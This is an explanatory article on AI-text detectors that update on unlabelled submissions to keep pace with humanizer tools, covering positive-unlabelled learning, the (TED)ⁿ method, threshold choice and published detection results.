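# Test-time adaptation against adversaries: can a detector that updates on unlabelled data keep up with a rewriting attacker?

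## What does it mean for a detector to update itself on unlabelled text?

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a large language model wrote a given text. Teachers, editors and hiring managers use detectors to check what they receive. Most detectors are fixed. The developer trains a model on texts of known authorship, and the model doesn't change until the next release. An updating detector keeps learning after release from the texts people send it, even though these are unlabelled, meaning that nobody has told the developer who wrote them. The general name for this is test-time adaptation. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tried it on AI-generated text in *Hitting a Moving Target* and knew of no earlier attempt.

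Detectors need updating because people can adapt to them once they are public. Anyone can submit a text and read the verdict, so someone who wants to pass off machine text as their own can keep editing and resubmitting until the verdict changes. They can also use a humanizer, which is a tool, prompt or model that rewrites machine text so that a detector classifies it as human. Humanizers are now common commercial products. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined eleven of them, using a public leaderboard that scores their output every month with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave the weakest tool's output a 0.13 probability of being human-written and the strongest tool's output 0.96. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten scientific abstracts after humanizing. Developers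 respond by training on humanized text, and new humanizers follow, in a cycle that Kevin Ren says "can go on forever" (quoted by Zewe in *Helping AI Text Detectors Keep up With Changing Conditions*, MIT News).

The operator receives honest essays, raw chatbot output, failed rewrites and the rewrite that evaded detection, all unlabelled and in unknown proportions. Labelling them afterwards is hard. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the later writers probably used a language model, so nobody can tell how many of those flags are mistakes.

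### From a score to a verdict

A text classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more machine-like the text appears to the model. The detector flags text that scores at or above a set threshold and passes the rest. Raising the threshold means fewer human-written texts are wrongly flagged, but more machine text gets through.

Many researchers set the threshold at 0.5. The alternative is to start from the most harmful error, a false accusation. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* reports that some students have sued their universities over accusations of AI cheating. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes their procedure, in which an institution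 decides what rate of false accusations it can accept and derives the threshold from that rate. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. They scored a set of human documents, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on one half, and checked it on the other half. Across nine detectors, the actual rate was 1.1% on one collection of texts and 0.9% on another.

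A set of real counts makes the usual measures concrete. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on human passages from before ChatGPT and on machine passages that imitated a particular author's style. These are the results for Originality.ai:

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passages | 244 | 53 | 297 |
| Human passages | 19 | 476 | 495 |

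AI recall is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, here 244 of 297, or 82.2%. Human recall is the share of human texts that it passes, 476 of 495, or 96.2%. The remaining 3.8% is the false-positive rate. (The other two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the human passages.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, 89.2%. Unlike plain accuracy, which is 90.9% here, it doesn't depend on the share of machine passages in the test.

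The fourth measure, AUC, is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC involves no threshold, so it can rise even when the detector catches fewer machine texts at the threshold an operator needs to limit false accusations. Shill and Nandi ran machine text through a paraphrasing model and scored it with Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labelled examples. AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but at a threshold set to flag 1% of clean human documents, the share of machine texts caught fell from 74% to 68%.

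### What changes after release

All these figures describe how a detector performs on a particular set of texts. They no longer apply when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the texts the detector receives differ from those it learned from. Ren and colleagues name three sources of distribution shift in AI-text detection.

Humanizers are the hostile source of shift. In one set of tests, Pangram detected 96% of naive AI text, meaning machine text produced without any attempt at evasion, but 27% of text rewritten with a prompt that the testers had developed against Pangram. New language models also cause a shift, though nobody intends it. Shortly after the release of GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram classified only 34% of that model's abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written. It did much better after its new version came out in May. The slowest source is change in human writing,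 as topics and phrases come and go. The first two sources mainly make a detector miss machine text, while this one makes it flag human text. Drift in human writing is also the hardest to correct by ordinary means, because any recent text from the internet may contain machine writing, and verified human text may have to be bought from writers.

### Learning from the inputs themselves

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define test-time adaptation as adapting an already trained model to unlabelled test data before making predictions. Unlike ordinary retraining, it needs no labels. To retrain a detector against a new humanizer, a developer has to find out that the humanizer exists, generate text with it, and train on that text under the label "machine". Test-time adaptation instead uses whatever text the detector receives.

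Test-time adaptation is less clearly distinct from domain adaptation, because the two differ more in timing than in algorithm. Domain adaptation combines labelled data from the old setting with unlabelled data from the new one, and developers typically do it once, before deployment. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out that the resulting model works only on the test distribution for which they prepared the data. This is a serious limit against an attacker, since the next humanizer produces a different distribution. Ren and colleagues gave ConDA, an existing domain-adaptation method for AI text, unlabelled text from the model it would face at test time. They found that it adapted well to that model but did poorly on models that were in neither its labelled nor its unlabelled data.

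Ren and colleagues' main method would not count as test-time adaptation under the strictest definition. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that use only the trained model and the new inputs. Ren and colleagues also keep a stock of labelled human text and train a new classifier on it together with the pool of new, unlabelled text, a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. This retraining takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so it could plausibly be repeated often.

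A second form of adaptation works on a stream of inputs. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds a side task to an image classifier. The program rotates a picture by a multiple of 90 degrees and the model predicts the angle, so the task needs no human labels. At test time, the model trains on the side task with each incoming picture, which adjusts the layers that both tasks share, and then classifies the picture. The online version keeps the adjustment for the next picture. For text, the equivalent side task is to predict words that the program has hidden.

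Tent, the third form, changes much less of the model. It works on neural networks that rescale their internal signals using averages and spreads recorded in training. Tent replaces these normalisation statistics with fresh ones from the current batch of inputs. It then tunes a small set of scales and shifts, under 1% of the model's parameters, to make the predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible classes. A prediction of 50% human and 50% machine has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 95% and 5% has about 0.29 bits. This makes sense for corrupted images, because more confident predictions on them are more often correct. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for fresh normalisation statistics alone.

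Tent can also make a model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues moved a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A survey, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), also warns that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate. This matters for detectors because a good humanizer produces text that the detector confidently classifies as human, and an update that rewards confidence doesn't push it to change that classification. The methods that Ren and colleagues tested don't depend on confidence in this way. One uses known human writing as a reference, and another uses the hidden-word task.

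### An idea from a world without opponents

Sun and colleagues originally tested these updates on fifteen types of image corruption, including blur, noise, snow and fog. They say that keeping each update makes sense if the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. Weather meets that condition well enough, since fog does not change in response to the model. But a person with a humanizer can read the detector's new verdicts and try something else.

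Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, noted the promising results of test-time adaptation on natural shifts, then attacked nine image-classification defences that use it. None was significantly better than a fixed model once the attacker knew how the defence worked. Those attackers had the model's full parameters and made tiny changes to single images, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a public text detector. But it does mean that success on natural shifts such as fog is weak evidence that a method will work against an attacker.

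Ordinary, inductive learning produces a general rule first and then applies it to new inputs. Transductive learning, an old idea in learning theory, uses the test inputs from the start. Given labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and a particular set of unlabelled points xₘ₊₁, …, xₘ₊ᵤ, the task is to label only those u points. *Learning by Transduction* (2013) describes this as inference "from particular to particular". Because the unlabelled points are part of the fitting, the way they cluster can move the boundary between the classes. According to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), transduction usually needs several test instances before it helps in practice, which may give text detection an advantage over classifying a single altered image.

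A busy detector receives plenty of unlabelled text, and machine texts resemble one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to own up to forbidden use of AI. An unusually large share of the apologies they received contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". Any one of those emails could have come from a contrite student, but the repetition across them revealed the use of AI. A fixed detector judges each email on its own, so it cannot use this kind of evidence, which is called homogeneity. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues went slightly beyond pure transduction by evaluating each updated detector on texts that came from the same sources as the unlabelled pool but were not in it.

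### The attacker, the operator and the test

The attacker chooses which language model to use, how to rewrite its output, and what to submit and when. The rewrite must keep the substance of the original to be worth passing off as human writing. The attacker sees the verdict, often with a score, on every text they submit, and may or may not know that the detector updates. They cannot see the detector's parameters or other people's submissions. The share of the pool that comes from attackers is unspecified. It determines how much evidence of the new rewriting style the operator receives, and how far an attacker could deliberately corrupt the update (poisoning).

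The operator controls the training method, the timing of updates and the threshold, and has a collection of text known to be written by humans, most of it before 2022. The operator sees every submission but doesn't know who or what wrote each one, or what share of the text overall is machine-written.

In each round k, the attackers rewrite their text in response to the verdicts they have seen, the operator updates the detector on the new pool, and the updated detector gives each text x a score sₖ(x). The operator then sets a threshold tₖ so that at most a share α of current human writing scores tₖ or higher, where α is fixed across rounds at, say, 1%. AI recall for the round is the share of newly rewritten texts that score tₖ or higher. The detector keeps up if this recall stays close to its recall on naive AI text round after round.

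Each update can change the scores of human texts as well, so the operator has to reset the threshold every time to hold the false-positive rate α fixed. This requires recent writing that is certainly human. Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so their false-positive rate could drift from one update to the next. A high AI recall in their results therefore counts as keeping up with the attacker only if human recall also held steady.

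## Why does a detector that stays fixed between releases fall behind?

Between releases, an attacker can submit as many rewrites as they like to the same detector, and recall doesn't show how much these repeated attempts help. Suppose a detector catches 90% of rewritten texts, and each new rewrite of an essay has an independent 10% chance of passing. After twenty tries, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 99% recall, it is still 18%. Rewrites of one essay aren't fully independent, which lowers these figures, but an attacker also learns what to change from each verdict, which raises them.

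An attacker can adapt faster than the developer can respond. When Ren and colleagues used a coding agent to attack Pangram, the agent needed about ten candidate prompts to find one that evaded the detector. The developer has to wait for labelled examples before retraining, then check that the new version doesn't flag more human writing than the old one.

### A game in which the detector moves first

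*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes this order of play as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible input. Contestant sees f, starts with some input x, and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant will change a rejected input if it can get it accepted at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the changed input matches the true class of the original. Economists call a game in which one player commits and the other responds a Stackelberg competition.

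A developer who knows what rewriting costs attackers can allow for it in advance, even when moving first. Suppose a single score measures how machine-like a text is. Human texts score below 3, naive AI texts score above 7, and attackers are willing to rewrite a text enough to lower its score by up to 2. Any threshold between 3 and 7 classifies the original texts perfectly. If the developer picks 6, an attacker can bring a machine text from 7.5 down to 5.5 and pass. If the developer picks 4, no attacker gets through, because rewritten text still scores above 5. Hardt and colleagues show that for a natural class of cost functions, the developer can get arbitrarily close to the best possible payoff even when learning only from labelled examples. For general cost functions, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding the best classifier as computationally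 intractable.

AI-text detection fits this hopeful version of the game poorly. As *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out, the standard game assumes that Contestant knows the classifier exactly, whereas users of a commercial detector see only its verdicts. That difference favours the developer, but verdicts were enough for the coding agent. The cost function is a bigger problem, because rewriting with a language model takes little effort and a developer has no good way of knowing how much the next humanizer will change a text. Ren and colleagues therefore leave costs out of their model and let the humanizer change machine text in any way, provided that some classifier can still tell the result from human writing.

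### Perfect on the training texts, wrong on the next ones

With only one number to consider, the developer could see the gap between 3 and 7 and choose where in it to set the threshold. But real detectors respond to a huge number of features, and the training texts occupy a small part of the space of possible texts. Ren and colleagues state in Observation 2.2 that if the family of available classifiers is rich enough, many classifiers in it separate human text from known machine text perfectly, and some of these misclassify rewritten text.

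The proof builds such a classifier from an ideal one that makes no mistakes, even on rewritten text. The authors assume that this ideal classifier exists. Let S be the set of texts it passes as human, so S contains all human text and no machine text. Now suppose that the humanizer does something new, so that part of its output lands in a region D where naive AI text never falls. Let C be the part of D outside S. C contains all the rewritten text in D, since none of it is in S, but no naive AI text and no human text.

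The last step is to change the ideal classifier only on C, so that it passes every text there as human. The changed classifier is still perfect on the training data, because no training text lies in C. After release, it passes every rewritten text that falls in C.

A developer can't tell from labelled pre-release data which of the two classifiers they have. That depends on the training method's tendencies, which are often good enough. Ren and colleagues also trained a fixed detector on RAID, a public benchmark whose machine texts come in eleven altered versions, made by simple operations such as swapping in synonyms. The detector caught at least 98% of the machine text in ten of the eleven versions, though it also flagged a quarter of the human text. In the eleventh, its recall averaged 60% and varied widely. Nobody had designed these alterations with that detector in mind, whereas an attacker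 who rewrites a text until it passes is, in effect, searching for C.

Even without an attacker, detectors do worse the more new machine text differs from the text they were trained on. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on single sentences from one language model and tested them on sentences from another. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences that gpt-oss-120b wrote, whereas detectors almost always caught more than 89% when the training and test models were the same. Ren and colleagues then measured how easily a simple classifier could tell each pair of models apart. Across pairs, the harder two models were to distinguish, the better a detector trained on one did on the other, with a correlation of 0.755, although they warn that results for individual pairs are noisy.

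### GPT-5.4 and Pangram

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. The next day, Masrour (2026) reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that Pangram had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 texts from the new model as fully AI-generated, a recall of 99.5%. Pangram had not yet trained on the model's output.

Ren and colleagues got their much lower figure of 34% by testing shortly after the release. They took 100 human-written abstracts from 2010, had several language models produce a version of each, and ran the originals and the new versions through Pangram 3.2. The detector correctly classified all the human originals and caught nearly all the abstracts from older models, but it classified 66% of GPT-5.4's versions as fully human. With 100 abstracts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between 34% and 99.5%.

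Ren and colleagues suggest that text length may be responsible, or that their prompt and subject matter were unfamiliar to Pangram. Neither can be the whole explanation, because Pangram caught the older models' versions of the same abstracts. A more plausible explanation is that their test combined a new model with an unfamiliar kind of request. Masrour generated the test texts with Pangram's own synthetic data pipeline, and the company's smaller first test used prompts for essays, emails and stories, so those requests were probably of a kind that Pangram had trained on, even though the model was new. When Ren and colleagues ran a separate experiment with their own detectors, an unfamiliar model lowered detection, and an unfamiliar rewriting prompt lowered it further.

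Pangram 3.3 came out on 13 May, 69 days after GPT-5.4. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the detector had recently labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported that detection had improved threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7. If these multiples refer to the share of texts caught, the old version caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro texts and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7 texts, so 34% for GPT-5.4 would not be unusual. Ren and colleagues saw detection of the GPT-5.4 abstracts improve with version 3.3.2, a bugfix released on 18 May. OpenAI had already announced a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April.

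This should have been an easy case for the developer. OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.4 to evade detectors and released it publicly. Pangram had access through OpenAI's API within an hour, so it could get labelled examples almost immediately. Pangram may have been slow partly because its own test gave it little reason to hurry. A detector's developer gets no release date for a private humanizer and no access to it.

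Retraining fixed the original problem. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram 3.3.2 flagged all 297 passages that GPT-5.5 and two other recent models wrote from plain prompts. But the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the style-imitating passages, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

### What labelled retraining can do

Developers can prepare for a new humanizer before it appears. The best evidence comes from Pangram's own staff. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, sorted them by the quality of their output, and trained a detector on text from the best ones. They limited their use of each tool to what a basic one-month subscription allowed. Humanized text made up about 0.68% of the training data, so they repeated it 18 times. They also ran human documents through the humanizers and kept the label "human" on them, so that the detector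 wouldn't learn to treat the effects of humanizing as a sign of AI.

Adding humanized text to the training data raised recall on humanized text from 73% to 97% at the default threshold, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.27% to 3.4%. When Masrour and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of human text, recall was 95.7% without the humanized training data and 98.3% with it. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more text overall, although the gap between the detectors might be wider under a stricter limit on false positives.

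Masrour and colleagues also trained a new humanizer on examples that had slipped past their detector, and the detector still caught 93.2% of its output without retraining. According to The Decoder, Pangram says its next version, Pangram 4, catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. But Masrour and colleagues' humanizer learned from only one batch of successes, whereas Ren and colleagues' coding agent kept revising its prompt in response to new verdicts. The agent evaded both Pangram 3.3.2 and detectors retrained on earlier rewritten text, though the retrained ones took more attempts.

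Adversarial training replaces the known humanizers with a simulated one. During training, an attacking program alters machine texts to fool the detector, and the detector learns from the results. Nobody has to label the texts, because the developer knows they started as machine text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector this way in *Iron Sharpens Iron* and cut the average success rate of a range of attacks to 5.53%. Some of the protection carries over to other rewriters. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), a detector trained against one paraphrasing model had an AUC above 0.94 on text from a different one.

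How far it carries over depends on how closely the simulated attacker resembles the real one. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) retested earlier adversarially trained detectors, including the one from *Iron Sharpens Iron*, against a stronger attack that rewrites text to seem more human. The detectors' performance fell close to chance. The training sets were very small (64 labelled examples), so this result may understate what the detectors can do with more data. Duan and colleagues' own detector did much better after training against a stronger simulated attacker. The developer does all this work before release, so it needs no sample of the real humanizer. But an attacker who does something the simulation didn't include still faces a fixed detector until the developer improves the simulation and retrains.

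The fastest form of labelled updating needs only about 25 examples. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its style, so that human and machine texts form separate clusters. They averaged the numbers for each class to find its centre. To adapt the detector to a new language model, a developer generates about 25 texts with that model and recalculates the machine centre, without retraining the model that converts the texts. This could plausibly take minutes once the developer has access to the new model. The update substantially improved detection of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, neither of which was represented in the detector's training data.

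Moving the centre helps only if the list of numbers still distinguishes the two classes. Without adaptation, Sandhan and colleagues' detector reached 97.8% accuracy on a collection of academic abstracts, a kind of text it had been trained on. On M4, a more varied collection that includes informal writing, it caught 4% of the machine text. Sandhan and colleagues didn't test whether adapting on 25 examples would fix a failure that large.

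The developer can easily get twenty-five examples from a model that anyone can use, but can't generate even one from a prompt that a student has written and shown to nobody. The operator receives the output of that prompt, because the student has to submit it to find out whether it passes, but it arrives without a label.

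## How can a detector learn from text that nobody has labelled?

An operator who can't label the pool can still learn by comparing it with a collection of text that people certainly wrote. Suppose a phrase appears in 2 of every 1,000 emails in the human collection and in 50 of every 1,000 in the pool. If people still write as they did before, they account for only about 2 of those 50, and machines must have written roughly 48. The operator has learned that machines use the phrase more often than people do, without needing any emails labelled "machine".

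An updating detector can make this comparison across a huge number of features at once, using positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which needs labelled examples of only one class (here, human text). *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2002) presents a version for people who have some papers on one subject and want to find more like them in a mixed collection, without labelling the papers on other subjects.

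With the human collection alone, a developer could only flag text that would be unusual for a person, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) describe in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* as the standard approach to novelty detection. A humanizer can evade such a detector by producing a fairly ordinary kind of text. With the pool, the operator can notice that an ordinary kind of text has become too common. Scott and Blanchard argue in *Novelty detection* that detectors trained with such a pool approach the best possible performance as data accumulate, whatever the new class looks like, which is useful because the attacker chooses what it looks like.

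### Passing as little of the pool as possible

Ren and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule for choosing a classifier (Observation 2.3). Among the classifiers that pass all known human text, they choose the one that passes the smallest share of the pool.

Take a pool that is 90% human text, 8% naive AI text and 2% rewritten text. Four possible classifiers would do as follows:

| Classifier | Known human text passed | Pool passed |
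|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Misses all rewritten text | 100% | 92% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 0% |

The operator rules out the classifier that flags everything, because it fails on known human text. Of the other three, the one that makes no mistakes passes the least text, so the operator chooses it. The operator only needs to know that 90% is less than 92%, not that 90% is the right answer. Ordinary training on labelled human and naive AI text can't separate the top two classifiers in the table, since both classify that text perfectly.

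The proof is short. Let H, A and R be the shares of human, naive AI and rewritten text that a classifier passes, and let p_H, p_A and p_R be the shares of the pool that each kind makes up. The share of the pool that the classifier passes is

U = p_H·H + p_A·A + p_R·R.

Every classifier under consideration passes all human text, so H = 1 and

U = p_H + p_A·A + p_R·R.

The last two terms can't be negative, so U is never below p_H. A classifier that makes no mistakes has A = 0 and R = 0, so it reaches p_H, which is therefore the minimum. Any classifier that reaches the minimum must have p_A·A + p_R·R = 0. Since p_A and p_R are greater than zero, A and R must both be zero. Every classifier that satisfies the rule therefore flags all the naive AI text and all the rewritten text.

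The proof does not depend on how the humanizer works or how much its output resembles naive AI text, but it does rely on three assumptions.

One is separability, meaning some available classifier must make no mistakes. If a quarter of the rewritten text is indistinguishable from human writing, any classifier that passes all human text must also pass that quarter, and the minimum rises from 90% to 90.5%. The operator would not notice, because they don't know the true human share.

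The known human text must also match the human text in the pool, because H stands for both in the proof. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the usual formal version of this requirement, in which the labelled examples are a random subset of everything in their class. A collection that mostly predates 2022 is not a random subset of what people write now, so the rule can favour a classifier that flags new kinds of human writing.

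Finally, the pool must contain some rewritten text. If p_R is zero, the term with R in it disappears and the rule no longer favours a classifier that catches rewritten text over one that misses it. The operator is then in the same position as with a fixed detector. An updating detector can therefore learn about a new humanizer only after someone has used it on texts in the pool, so the detector classifies the earliest of those texts before learning from them.

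### Pass rates in place of labels

Few real classifiers pass all human text, so a usable rule has to allow for some false positives. Liu and colleagues show how to do this with a small piece of algebra. A classifier makes two kinds of error. It passes machine text, which makes up U − p_H·H of the pool, and it flags human text, which makes up p_H·(1 − H). Adding these together gives

error = U − p_H + 2·p_H·(1 − H).

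The operator can measure U on the pool and H on the human collection. The human share p_H is unknown, but it is the same for every classifier. If the operator keeps H close to 1, the last term stays small, so the classifier with the lowest U has close to the lowest error.

In the example, the classifier that misses all rewritten text has an error of 0.92 − 0.90, or 2%. A classifier that catches all machine text but flags 1% of human text passes 89.1% of the pool and has a lower total error of 0.891 − 0.90 + 0.018, or 0.9%. But in a pool of 10,000 texts, this second classifier would wrongly flag 90 human texts, while the first would miss 200 machine texts and flag no human text. A university might well prefer the first classifier. Liu and colleagues' relaxed rule suits such an operator, who fixes the share of human text that the classifier must pass, say 99%, and then looks for the classifier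 that meets this requirement while passing the least of the pool.

The reasoning so far assumes that the pool and the human collection are unlimited. With a limited number of texts, a sufficiently flexible classifier can achieve the best possible result under the rule by memorising the known human texts and flagging everything else, including the whole pool. That classifier would be useless in practice. This problem is in some tension with the argument against fixed detectors, which relied on a rich family of classifiers, because the operator needs more text to rule out memorising as the family gets richer.

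Liu and colleagues prove that enough examples will rule it out, and that the number needed grows with the family's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of texts that the family can divide into "human" and "machine" in every possible way. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) adds that the operator needs plenty of both labelled and unlabelled text, since more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Homogeneity among machine texts should help, because a simple rule based on a pattern they share can flag hundreds of them at once.

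### How much of the pool is human?

Liu and colleagues warned that the rule is hard to apply directly. A detector either passes a text or flags it, so a tiny change to a neural network usually leaves the counts unchanged, and training has no indication of which changes would help. Practical methods instead start with guesses about which pool texts are machine-written, train on those guesses, and then improve them. This requires a rough estimate of how much of the pool is human.

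Without further assumptions, nobody can work out how much of an unlabelled pool is machine text. A pool that seems to be 90% human and 10% machine could equally be 80% human and 20% machine, with half of the machine text distributed exactly like human writing. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists irreducibility as the weakest of the standard assumptions that rule this out. In detection, this means that machine text must not be a mixture that includes the distribution of human writing.

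Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, make a more practical assumption, about the classifier's scores. (Saurabh Garg, who led this work, is not the Garg who worked with Ren.) They first train a classifier to tell known human text from pool text. This looks like a strange task, because most of the pool may be human too. But the classifier can still learn to rank texts correctly. For any kind of text, compare how common it is in the pool with how common it is in human writing:

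pool frequency ÷ human frequency = p_H + (1 − p_H) × (machine frequency ÷ human frequency).

This ratio is higher for kinds of text that are more typical of machines. It is lowest for text that only people write, where the machine frequency is zero and the ratio equals p_H, the number the operator wants.

To find the human share of the pool, Garg and colleagues take human texts and pool texts that they kept out of training and score each one for how human it looks. They then pick a cut-off and look only at the texts above it, the "top bin". Suppose 30% of the human texts and 27% of the pool texts score above the cut-off. If no machine text scores that high, the pool texts in the top bin are all human, and the human share of the pool is 27/30, or 90%.

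A higher cut-off makes the top bin purer but leaves fewer texts to count, so the estimate gets noisier. Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, calculates the ratio and its margin of error at each possible cut-off, then picks the cut-off where the sum of the two is lowest.

Machine texts in the top bin always make the estimate of the human share too high. In the same example, if 5% of machine texts also score above the cut-off, the top bin contains 27.5% of the pool, and the estimated human share is 27.5/30, or 91.7%. The error equals (1 − p_H) times the ratio of the share of machine texts above the cut-off to the share of human texts above it. Here it is 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2% of the pool that is rewritten text. A humanizer that gets a few texts into the top bin could therefore lead the operator to count most of the rewritten text as human.

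The purity of the top bin also depends on the classifier. Garg and colleagues tested their full method on pools in which half of the examples belonged to the known class. On film reviews, with a pre-trained language model, the estimate of that share was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On photographs, it was off by 2.6 points with a modern image network and by 22.5 points with a much simpler one. An error as large as the last would make the estimate useless in a pool where only a tenth of the text came from machines.

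### Set aside, train, repeat

Garg and colleagues combine this estimate with training in a loop called (TED)ⁿ, short for Transform-Estimate-Discard. Applied to AI-text detection, it works as follows:

1. Split both the human collection and the pool into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a classifier for a while to tell the human collection from the pool, as if every pool text were machine-written.
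3. Estimate the human share of the pool from the top bin of the held-out texts.
4. Rank the pool's training texts by how human they look, and set aside the top part, equal in size to the estimated human share.
5. Train the classifier on the human collection as "human" and the remaining pool texts as "machine", going through them once.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the training error settles.

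If the operator estimates that 90% of a pool of 10,000 texts is human, they set aside 9,000 texts and train the detector on the other 1,000 as machine text. At first, the 1,000 will probably include some human texts, and the 9,000 some rewritten ones. But the detector ranks the whole pool again each round, so a text set aside in one round can become a training example in the next. As the ranking improves, the training labels become more accurate, which improves the ranking further.

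The operator sets texts aside because neural networks memorise. If the operator kept treating every pool text as machine-written, the network would eventually memorise the individual human texts and confidently label them "machine". Garg and colleagues saw this with photographs they had divided into two classes. Simple training against the pool reached 76.9% accuracy, even though they used the true labels to choose when to stop. (TED)ⁿ reached 82.7% without using the true labels this way. The warm-up in step 2 is needed because an untrained classifier often estimates the known share at close to 100%, which would mean setting aside the whole pool.

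Liu and colleagues had earlier looked for reliable examples of off-topic documents, which correspond to machine text here. They moved some of the known on-topic documents into the mixed set as "spies" and checked how the classifier scored them. An unlabelled document that scored well below the spies was probably off-topic. The held-out human texts in (TED)ⁿ serve much the same purpose, since they show how the classifier scores human text that it hasn't trained on.

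(TED)ⁿ comes with weaker guarantees than Observation 2.3. Garg and colleagues show that, given the true share and unlimited data, a round of setting aside and training can't increase their measure of the classifier's loss. But the loop could still settle on a classifier that misses some rewritten text, so experiments are needed to test whether it finds the right one in practice.

Ren and colleagues use (TED)ⁿ to train DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on English text, to classify individual sentences from scientific abstracts. They make three passes over the training data. For their tests against humanizers, they use 4,000 human abstracts as the known class and build the pool from another 4,000 human abstracts and machine versions of them. They set aside a quarter of the pool to estimate the human share. Machine text makes up 75% of the sentences in this pool, far more than in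 the 90/8/2 example. The method did well in these tests, which is promising, but a mostly human pool leaves less room for error in the estimate.

### Adding labelled machine text

PU learning does not use the labelled machine text that every detector company already has. Ren and colleagues also test a variant that does, called PNU (positive, negative and unlabelled) learning. In one set-up, they use 1,000 human abstracts and 500 naive AI versions with labels, plus 2,000 human and 2,000 rewritten abstracts without labels. As before, they estimate the human share of the unlabelled pool and divide it into probable human and probable machine text. They then train the classifier on all four groups, and the developer can choose how much weight each gets.

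The proof still holds if the operator adds labelled machine text and requires the classifier to flag all of it. A classifier that makes no mistakes already meets this requirement, so the minimum stays at p_H and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The labels can also help in practice, because the classifier doesn't have to learn what naive AI text looks like from unlabelled data. Ren and colleagues expect this kind of combination to work best in real use.

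However, old examples of machine text can also mislead a detector. In *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification* (2010), Li, Liu and Ng studied cases where the known class stays the same but the other class changes, as happens when a new humanizer appears. In their experiments, PU learning was much more accurate than ordinary training on both classes when the other class had changed, and about as accurate when it hadn't. They concluded that developers should discard the old negative examples. That seems too drastic for PNU, which also learns from current text in the pool, but their results are a good reason to give old machine text less weight when a new humanizer's output is very different.

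The developer can also reverse the roles, using machine text as the known class and treating whatever else is in the pool as human. Ren and colleagues do this when human writing has changed and few recent examples are certified as human. It is a poor defence against an unknown humanizer, because the classifier would tend to treat unfamiliar text as human.

### Learning from hidden words

Ren and colleagues also adapt a detector with test-time training, a method Sun and colleagues developed for images. Before release, the developer uses labelled text to train the detector both to identify machine-written text and to predict hidden words. The two tasks share a set of layers called the encoder. After release, only the hidden-word task adjusts the encoder, so the method needs neither a new collection of human-written text nor an estimate of how much of the incoming text is human-written.

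Ren and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 4,000 human abstracts and 4,000 naive AI abstracts. They then gave it a stream of half human and half rewritten text, in batches of 64 sentences or two abstracts. The detector adapted well to the rewritten text. This method suits an operator who doesn't have time to collect a large pool of text, because the model can update on each batch before classifying it.

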